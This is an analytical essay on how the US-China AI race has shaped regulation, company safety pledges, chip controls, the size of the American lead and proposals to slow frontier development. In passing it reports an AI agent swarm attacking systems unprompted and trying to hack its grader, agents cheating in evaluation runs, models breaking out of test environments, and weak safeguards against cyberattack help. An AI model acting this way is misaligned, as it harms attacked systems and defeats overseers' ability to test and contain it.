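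Trump's new order doesn't mention China. His stated aims were to keep the American lead and to free AI from "engineered social agendas". David Sacks linked the repeal to China a week later. DeepSeek had released R1 on the day of the repeal, and Sacks, quoted in Transformer, wrote that R1 proved Trump right because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 came out too late to have caused the repeal, though a general wish to beat China may have contributed. It is also unclear how much safety was lost, since companies could still test their models without Biden's order.

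By July the race was the official reason for deregulating. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the White House, said American companies had to be free of red tape for the country to keep its lead. It told agencies to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective. It also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations to find any that placed too heavy a burden on AI innovation. But it said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

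In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The moratorium never became law. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, treats it as the high point of a way of thinking he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice".

In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). In June 2026, House members of both parties proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

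So far, none of this has stopped the states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were passing more AI rules, not fewer, six months after Trump's warning. In late November, the privacy group EPIC was still fighting the federal government's attempts to block state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

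The clearest case of the rivalry blocking a safety measure came in September 2026. Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The next day, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

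But Trump also said that "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump's allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving. A president who doesn't believe in the danger might refuse a slowdown even if China had no AI industry.

Remarks by Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, are better evidence that the rivalry matters. He said AI needed guardrails so that it "doesn't run away", but he didn't want the country to lose its edge over China as a result. Johnson apparently sees some danger and still hesitates over guardrails because of the competition.

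### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, defines the Regulation Sacrifice as the belief that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove. A country that believes this puts off regulation until it has won. If its rivals reason the same way, they all end up with dangerous technology and few safeguards. Abiri argues that the sacrifice fails even if national security is all that matters, because it depends on three beliefs that he thinks are wrong.

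Abiri questions whether a lead in AI will last, citing a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China.

Chatbot ratings are weak evidence of which country's models are better at AI research, the ability that would matter most in an intelligence explosion. A short lead also supports the other side's argument in one respect, because if the United States is only a few months ahead, a rule that slows it by a few months could eliminate that lead.

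The second belief is that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter. Abiri replies with examples from other industries:

- The British financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, and they won authorisation 40% faster than usual.
- The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and charged drug companies fees to help pay for it.
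- Environmental rules have tended to encourage innovation, according to a review of 58 studies, and California's requirement for zero-emission cars helped Tesla grow.

These are good reasons to think that well-designed rules burden companies less than they claim. But the drug example compares a slow regulator with a faster one, and drug companies would presumably move faster still with no review. None of the examples involves a safety test whose results might require a company to stop.

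Abiri's evidence from China suggests the opposite. Arguing that China isn't a lawless rival, he reports that regulators there held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months, a long time in AI, while they assessed its security. He also admits that bad regulation can be costly, citing the American banking rules passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

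The third belief is that arriving first makes a country safer, even if it takes fewer precautions. Abiri thinks a country that rushes will soon face adversaries with the same abilities, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and may eventually deploy an AGI it can't control. This argument is close to Katzke and Futerman's case against racing, and it depends on the same unsettled questions about how hard AI is to control.

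Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice is a bad trade-off, but he also has to show that rivalry led governments to make it. His evidence is mostly statements by politicians and companies, though for China he also cites a change in the rules. Regulators published a strict draft for generative AI in 2023, then dropped a general requirement for companies to get a licence before launch. They kept security assessments and required AI to respect "core socialist values". Abiri acknowledges that outsiders can't see how Beijing makes such decisions, so the evidence that competition caused the change is circumstantial.

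### Promises that companies changed

Google promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in early 2025, when two of its executives wrote that "democracies should lead" in a global competition over AI. Their statement appeals fairly directly to national rivalry, although the change also allowed Google to compete for more military contracts.

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. Under the policy, the company would stop training any model that reached a given level of ability unless it could be certain the model was safe. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a more flexible policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

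Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the levels of ability meant to trigger stricter safeguards had proved hard to recognise. For example, its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might not be able to put some of the safeguards planned for later models in place by itself.

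The announcement doesn't mention China. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so the executive's remark would make sense even without a foreign rival. China may still have mattered indirectly. Anthropic complained that governments had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth", and in Washington fear of China is a large reason for that shift. Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually impose similar rules on everyone, but federal rules didn't come, so keeping its promise would have meant stopping alone.

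The new policy isn't weaker in every way. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, sends some of these reports to outside experts, and publicly grades its progress on its safety goals. But those goals aren't binding, and the new policy drops the automatic stop, which was the part of the old policy Anthropic was most likely to follow when stopping became expensive.

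Competition has also spread safety practices. Anthropic adopted a safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. But companies can easily copy a rival's policy while it requires little of them, and the first version of Anthropic's applied its strictest safeguards only to models that nobody had built yet.

### Where the speed comes from

Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion in China. Those figures leave out government money, which matters more in China. According to Kyle Chan, American companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into new data centres by 2026, many times what Alibaba planned to spend.

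Competition among American companies is a simpler explanation for why they are spending this much than a desire to stay far ahead of China, though that desire could also be the reason. An American developer that falls six months behind will probably lose customers and staff to another American developer before it loses them to a Chinese one. In Gan's model, labs race each other even without a foreign rival.

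Commercial and national rivalry can overlap. When a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 beats American ones on benchmarks, American companies have a business reason to respond, just as they would if the model came from France.

Direct government spending is too small to explain much of the speed of AI development. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after years of warnings about China. The 2024 request was less than 2% of what private investors put into American AI that year.

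Help with land and electricity could matter more, because companies can't run their chips without power. In the 2025 plan, the White House said that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly expanded its grid. It proposed to exempt many data centre projects from detailed environmental review and to open federal land for data centres and the power plants that supply them. The government's *AI Action Plan* website lists an executive order, signed on 23 July 2025, on faster permits for data centres.

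Trump had other reasons to want this. He declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, and he opposes many environmental rules whether or not they affect AI. The race with China may matter more when data centres are unpopular, because it gives him an answer to complaints about water and electricity bills. Superville and Tang report that he kept supporting data centres in 2026 even as politicians in both parties distanced themselves and many towns tried to block them.

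Sacks responded to the September call for a slowdown by saying that Amodei and the other company leaders were setting the pace themselves and could simply agree to stop. He has a point about who is setting the pace, but the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. They needed the government to hold everyone back, and Trump refused because of China. The rivalry may therefore affect speed most by preventing Washington from slowing a race that American companies would be running anyway.

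### What the chip controls did

American chip controls have probably slowed Chinese AI and sped up the development of China's chip industry. The effect on AI is easier to see, because Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. They would probably have had fewer of them than American companies even without the controls, because they have less money.

Abiri argues that scarcity also led Chinese engineers to use resources more efficiently. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million to train a model that performed about as well as one that cost an American company roughly $100 million, though the full cost of developing DeepSeek's model was probably much higher. As Amodei pointed out, training was getting cheaper everywhere, so some of that saving would have happened anyway.

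The controls also led Beijing to speed up work on its own chips, which have taken a growing share of the Chinese market. But market share can rise because foreign competitors have left, and Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. So far, the controls have probably deprived China of more computing power than they have prompted its factories to add. That could change within a few years if the factories keep improving.

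Neither effect has done much to delay the first AGI, which an American company is most likely to build. The controls might even help American developers slightly. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, some of the chips that China can't buy will go to American data centres.

### Safety measures that rivalry didn't stop

Governments have continued to regulate AI despite the rivalry. Anthropic points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's codes of practice under its AI Act, which require the most advanced developers to publish their plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. These obligations are milder than the testing that California's failed SB 1047 would have required.

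Fear of China has also been a reason for more caution. In the 2025 plan, the White House wrote that adversaries would probably soon have the same dangerous abilities as American models. It therefore wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test leading models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Bullock (2025) welcomed this section in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* but noted that the plan's value would depend on how agencies implemented it. The plan proposed testing models in partnership with developers and gave the government no power to stop a release.

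The same plan called for a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. The White House's reason was military, since nobody can reliably predict what today's models will do, which makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. Armed forces that want dependable weapons share some interests with people who worry about losing control of AI, though a system can be reliable on the battlefield and still be unsafe once it is much more capable.

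Rivals also have a strong reason to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them has the model. The White House wanted defence and intelligence agencies to help companies guard against hackers and disloyal employees. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. Without a foreign adversary, the government would have much less reason to provide that help. Better security also keeps dangerous models away from criminals, and might make it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself elsewhere.

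### The same years without China

No one can observe what would have happened since 2025 without the rivalry, and the other countries that might serve as a comparison were affected by it too. Britain is one of the more useful comparisons because it isn't trying to beat China to AGI. Its ministers still delayed a comprehensive AI bill, worried that strict rules might scare off investment, so governments evidently avoid regulating AI for ordinary economic reasons too. But the Trump administration was also pressing its allies to deregulate, so the race may have had some influence on Britain's decision.

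Politicians' stated motives don't settle the matter either. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If that's true, many people who cite China probably want something else, but citing it also works, and some of these policies would have failed without it.

It would therefore be a mistake to put a number on how many months the rivalry has taken off the time to AGI, or how much it has added to the risk. Trump might well have repealed Biden's order even if China had no AI industry, and American companies would still have raced one another. It is harder to say how the rivalry affected the response in September 2026, when the heads of several leading companies asked to slow down. Without it, Trump might still have refused, but Johnson would have had one less reason to hesitate.

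## How large the American lead is, and whether it would be spent on safety

By most estimates, the best Chinese AI models of 2026 have been four to eight months behind the best American ones. An American developer could in principle spend those months on testing and alignment work and still finish ahead of China, but it would also have to worry about other American developers, which may be much closer.

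### The gap in months

Evaluators usually measure the lead by running a Chinese model through benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI, and working out how long ago an American model first did as well. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. It also has a separate index for hacking skills, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses for a narrower comparison. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute also publish estimates.

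| Evaluator | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
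| Barry | GLM-5.3 against closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

The best open-weight models of 2026, which anyone can download, have mostly been Chinese. Comparing them with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, therefore gives some idea of the gap between the countries, though only a rough one. CAISI thought GLM-5.2, from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world when it came out, but still behind the American frontier.

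The lead may be shrinking. The AI Security Institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between the two countries has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023, so a change of two or three months could easily be noise.

Other estimates of the lead differ widely. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. In July, analysts thought Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, could narrow the gap to within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Three days later, British and American government testers released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested K3 on tasks such as turning a known software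 flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. K3 had beaten leading American systems on several benchmarks but was far behind in other areas. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to reach the level of one American model on one index but trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

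The lead is also hard to measure in months because developers release models weeks or months apart, and two models rarely get exactly the same score. An evaluator must therefore decide which older American model counts as the equal of a new Chinese one. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this choice can make the gap look too long or too short. A percentage lead like Stanford's is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't translate into any particular number of months.

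A gap in months can also shrink while the gap in ability grows, because four months covers more progress when AI improves faster. On Epoch AI's index, the recent four-month gap between open-weight and closed models was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many OpenAI and Anthropic staff think the strongest models inside their companies have become too dangerous to release. If those models are much stronger than the public ones, the real American lead is probably longer than the table shows, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally good models of their own.

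A developer considering a pause needs a forecast of how long China will take to match today's best American model. That forecast depends on how much compute and talent China will have, and on how much AI speeds up AI development.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's work in the winter of 2024-25 supports estimates of the American lead ranging from nothing to nearly a year. R1 caused so much alarm in January 2025 because it seemed to show that the lead had vanished, and according to Business Today it briefly matched the best American system that February. But R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1, and Amodei placed V3, the model R1 was built on, seven to ten months behind American models.

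Later evidence favours the longer estimates of the American lead. Fifteen months after R1, CAISI found DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American models, the same gap Amodei had estimated for V3. China did not overtake the United States with R1, and the gap did not narrow steadily afterwards.

### Chips, smuggling and distillation

America's lead in compute is much larger than its lead in models. In November 2025, Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the compute advantage at about ten to one. Nvidia designs better chips than any Chinese company, and Huawei's output is tiny compared with what Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, can make. Alexander says China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production.

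Alexander also reports projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and if the United States let Nvidia sell China its advanced chips, it would fall to about 2. By the first two figures, smuggling would roughly triple the compute China adds, so about two-thirds of it would come from smuggled chips.

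Smugglers buy chips through companies in other countries, especially Singapore and Malaysia. Nvidia and other chip companies lobby against scrutiny of where those chips end up. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency responsible for stopping the trade, has about $50 million a year to spend on chip enforcement. Alexander compares this with the offers of up to $1 billion that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly made to individual AI researchers. Chinese companies have also gained computing power by renting American chips abroad.

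Distillation also narrows the gap, by sparing a developer much of the trial and error that went into the original model. But a developer can only copy abilities that appear in the American model's outputs. American companies try to block requests for help with hacking, which may be one reason Kimi K3 did so much better on general benchmarks than on cyberattacks.

A follower that relies on distillation will stay close behind the leader but has no obvious way to overtake it. It also has less to copy when American companies hold back their strongest models, so delaying a release would reduce the American lead by less than it first appears.

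### Alexander's estimate

Alexander tried to work out how much of the American lead safety rules would really use up.

He started with two laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and a similar federal proposal. They would require the biggest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. The non-profits METR and Apollo Research do similar testing, and he put their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, a thousand times as much. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true cost of compliance about ten times higher, or 1% of the cost of training. He added another 1% for the rules that safety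 advocates were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

If training costs 2% more, an American company that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as large. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. Suppose every further tenfold increase is worth the same. A rule that makes training k times as expensive then costs

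T × log₁₀(k),

where T is the value of a tenfold advantage, between 12 and 24 months. The same formula gives the cost of letting China's share of compute grow.

| Change | k | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's estimate for safety rules | 1.02 | 3 to 6 days |
| The same rules at ten times the cost | 1.2 | 1 to 2 months |
| Ten rules that each add 10% | 2.6 | 5 to 10 months |
| A compute advantage of 2 instead of 10 | 5 | 8 to 17 months |

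The last row is why Alexander finds it odd that David Sacks opposes safety rules but favours selling chips to China. On these numbers, the chip sales could matter a hundred times as much as the safety rules. The comparison is a little unfair, since a ratio of 2 in the chips added in a single year would take time to lower the overall ratio, but the difference is too large for that to change the conclusion.

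Alexander isn't sure that safety rules would shorten the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which makes the models harder for Chinese spies to steal. Chips that report their location would help catch smugglers. And a modest rule that prevented a disaster could also prevent the much harsher rules that would follow one.

The blogger Rohit Krishnan (not the White House adviser) accepts most of this in his reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, but rejects the 2% figure. He argues that a company can't isolate its safety work, because everyone else has to wait for it. Facebook's lawyers make up about 2.5% of its staff, and he is sure they slow the company down by far more than that. He also thinks rules tend to accumulate, and suspects that the ambitious young engineers AI companies want to hire would avoid a place with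 a lot of compliance work.

Amodei has had the opposite experience with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors then took an interest in the same practice. He has an obvious reason to say so, but Krishnan offers no evidence to the contrary.

Krishnan's other main objection is to Alexander's account of China's plans, in which China is content to stay a year or two behind in models while it puts AI into robots, drones and factories faster than the United States does. Krishnan calls this claim "awfully load bearing". He points out that the head of DeepSeek already believes in superintelligence, and that the Communist Party has often moved large amounts of money very quickly once it saw an opportunity. This is a fair warning about the 2030s, but it affects the estimate less than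 he suggests, because even if China's leaders changed their minds, the country would not have many more advanced chips within a year or two.

The argument depends mostly on the 2% figure. For rules like SB 53, Alexander is probably right even if Krishnan is too, since making them ten times as expensive would still mean a delay of only a month or two. But a percentage of training costs is the wrong measure for a rule that requires a company to wait. Waiting 90 days costs very little money compared with training a model, and it could use up a large part of the lead.

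The lead is also shorter than Alexander assumed. A tenfold advantage in compute should be worth one to two years, but evaluators find a lead of four to eight months. Distillation explains part of the difference. American compute is also divided among several companies, which use much of it to serve customers, so none of them has ten times as much available for one model as its closest Chinese rival. Smuggling can't explain the difference, because Alexander's ten-to-one ratio already includes smuggled chips.

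### Amodei's proposals

By the autumn of 2026 some American companies were asking for rules that would make them wait. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two things changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

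His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest American developers had endorsed a slower pace.

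In Part 2, published on 30 November, he turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The legislation would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

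Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the law to shut out small ones. He argued that a big developer with one family of models can absorb the fixed cost of tests and audits, but that the many businesses building small custom models can't. This is a good objection to a law that covers everyone. Amodei's outline is for frontier models, which few small companies make, so the strength of the objection depends on which models Congress decides to cover. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, and a law that addressed that worry would be open to Sacks's criticism.

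The wait could favour Anthropic more than the tests would, because if every company has to wait after each of its own models, their order stays the same, which benefits the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning and is about to sell shares to the public. He wants the industry to have less power to regulate itself, and Amodei says much the same. Karpf's criticism is therefore a reason for officials to write the rules, not a reason to have no rules.

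### The wait and the lead

A wait of 60 to 90 days equals a quarter to three-quarters of the measured lead over China. The obvious objection is in the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

But a company's researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait, so the time lost depends on how much faster they would have worked with the new one. If the new model would have made them 1.5 times as fast, they would do in a 90-day wait what would have taken 60 days with it, and the company would lose 30 days. If it would have made them ten times as fast, the company would lose 81 days.

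The company would have to wait again after each much stronger model. If nothing else changed, a six-month lead would cover six waits that each used up 30 days of it, but only two that each used up 81. A wait therefore uses up the least lead when AI adds little to research, and the most during an intelligence explosion, when it would be most needed.

Amodei proposes using better security, and the limits on chips, remote access and distillation that Anthropic had already asked for, to lengthen the lead while the United States uses it up. If these measures gave the United States the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible, it could wait several times, even if each wait used up the larger amount of lead. With the present lead, it could wait perhaps twice. Neither lead would provide the full "extra year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk, unless the United States was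 willing to use up nearly all of a very long lead or China also slowed down.

### When American companies are weeks apart

A company decides how long to wait by looking at its nearest competitor, which is probably American. Suppose the leading developer is three weeks ahead of the next American company and six months ahead of China, and waiting 90 days sets it back by 30 days. The United States is still more than five months ahead of China, but the best AI now belongs to a company that didn't wait, so the delay hasn't made the most dangerous system in the world any safer.

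Companies' voluntary measures fit this pattern. Anthropic now waits 14 days before a new model may work on improving future ones, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. By the calculation above, if the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays the company by less than five days. A company can probably accept that delay without any help from the law.

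Anthropic has also put off training its next model from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security around its weights. VandeHei and Allen give the delay as six weeks, which could be more than Anthropic's whole lead over the next American company. This is the best evidence so far that a leading developer will voluntarily give up some of its lead for safety. But one delay, by the company that was calling for delays, is weak evidence of what the others would do. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American earlier in 2026 that there was no chance of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk has since publicly backed the idea, but doing so didn't require him to give anything up.

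Sacks suggested that the companies simply agree to stop, and Bolt (2026) applauded the suggestion in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Such an agreement may break antitrust law, because competitors would be jointly holding back their products. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support. In November he added that one company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk.

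A law that bound every American developer would remove most of this problem, since none of them would fall behind the others by waiting. They could then use the months of lead over China for safety work. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no such law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and say that AI will be a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

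## What difference it would make which country got there first

A longer American lead is worth having only if the outcome would be worse if China led. If the winner loses control of its AI, which country won matters only because one country's developers might have taken more care than the other's to prevent that. If the winner keeps control, its values and institutions matter a great deal.

Few decisions are a choice between American and Chinese AGI. A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 forum discussion, suggested that most policies affect something smaller, such as whether China gets AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after. Even if a Chinese victory would be terrible, a policy that changes the gap by a few months prevents only part of the harm.

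### How careful the developers are

The broadest comparison of safety practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. American companies took the top four places, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Two of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, came next, ahead of Elon Musk's xAI, which is also American. xAI failed, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

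None of those three had published a safety framework like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and described leaving the most extreme risks to the government as "complete passivity". The American companies do have frameworks, but some lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause on their own. No company in any country got more than a C- on existential safety, which includes the risk of losing control of AI.

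These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, and neither did xAI or Mistral. A company that tests its models thoroughly but doesn't publish the results would get little credit.

The same problem affects a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine leading Chinese developers released 857 models between 2021 and September 2026. They published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by launch day. The companies may have tested many of the others privately, but private tests don't reassure a rival that is deciding whether it can risk slowing down.

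Outside testers don't have to rely on what developers disclose. When CAISI (2026) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did and helped to develop cyberattacks, though it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

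American developers are clearly ahead at preventing misuse. This is some evidence that they are more careful in general, since preventing misuse takes staff, money and a willingness to annoy customers, but it is weak evidence that they are better at alignment.

Testing whether AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks comes closer to measuring alignment. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Two Google models cheated in 8.0% and 62.8% of runs. All four models are American, so on this measure it matters a great deal which American company wins, and even which of its own models that company relies on. Developers in both countries have also had trouble containing their models. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 broke out of a test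 environment, after similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

### Giving the weights away

The clearest difference in practice is that Chinese companies usually let anyone download their best models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release powerful models this way, and treats them as a growing threat to American security. Users who run a model on their own hardware can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

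In August 2026 Z.ai showed some caution about this. Its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. The company's description of *GLM-5.3* says its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that Z.ai admitted it would have no control over how people used or changed the model after release. OpenAI and Anthropic have set more lasting limits. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, they require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking.

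If a Chinese company built a superintelligence and published its weights, nobody could control who used it, but such a release seems unlikely. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could stop open releases whenever it wanted and so far hasn't seen a risk that outweighs the benefits. Those benefits exist partly because China is behind. Open models win attention and goodwill for Chinese companies, which don't have enough chips to serve many users themselves. Alibaba, which has far more computing power than the start-ups, kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, probably for business reasons, though it resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8.

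Several Chinese experts also told Webster that if advanced AI turns out to be dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first, and Beijing will have time to react. If China took the lead, it would no longer have that warning, and it would have more to lose by giving its models away. Today's open releases and Beijing's relaxed attitude to them are therefore a poor guide to how a Chinese company would behave if it were ahead.

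### Chinese rules and safety research

China regulates AI much more heavily than the United States does, so if safety depended on regulation alone, it would be safer for China to get there first. Chinese developers have to register their models and have them tested. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls these rules the most extensive and detailed in the world, and says they haven't dramatically slowed innovation.

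Most of those tests, however, check for politically sensitive content. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says that regulators still care mainly about such content, and much less about catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes human control. The leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the regulators' rules. A model can pass a censor's test by hiding the truth about a massacre, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that some of what the Chinese state calls safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

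But a government that already has a system for testing models can add new tests to it, and Beijing has begun to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found more about catastrophic risk in the second version of China's national AI safety framework than in the first. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in late 2025 that AGI could escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. A few months later, *AI Safety in China #26* reported that a state-backed tester had overhauled its safety benchmark to focus much more on the dangers of the most advanced models. By September 2026, *AI Safety in China* had reported that China's AI regulator had brought up the risk of losing control of AI, and that a third version of the framework was out.

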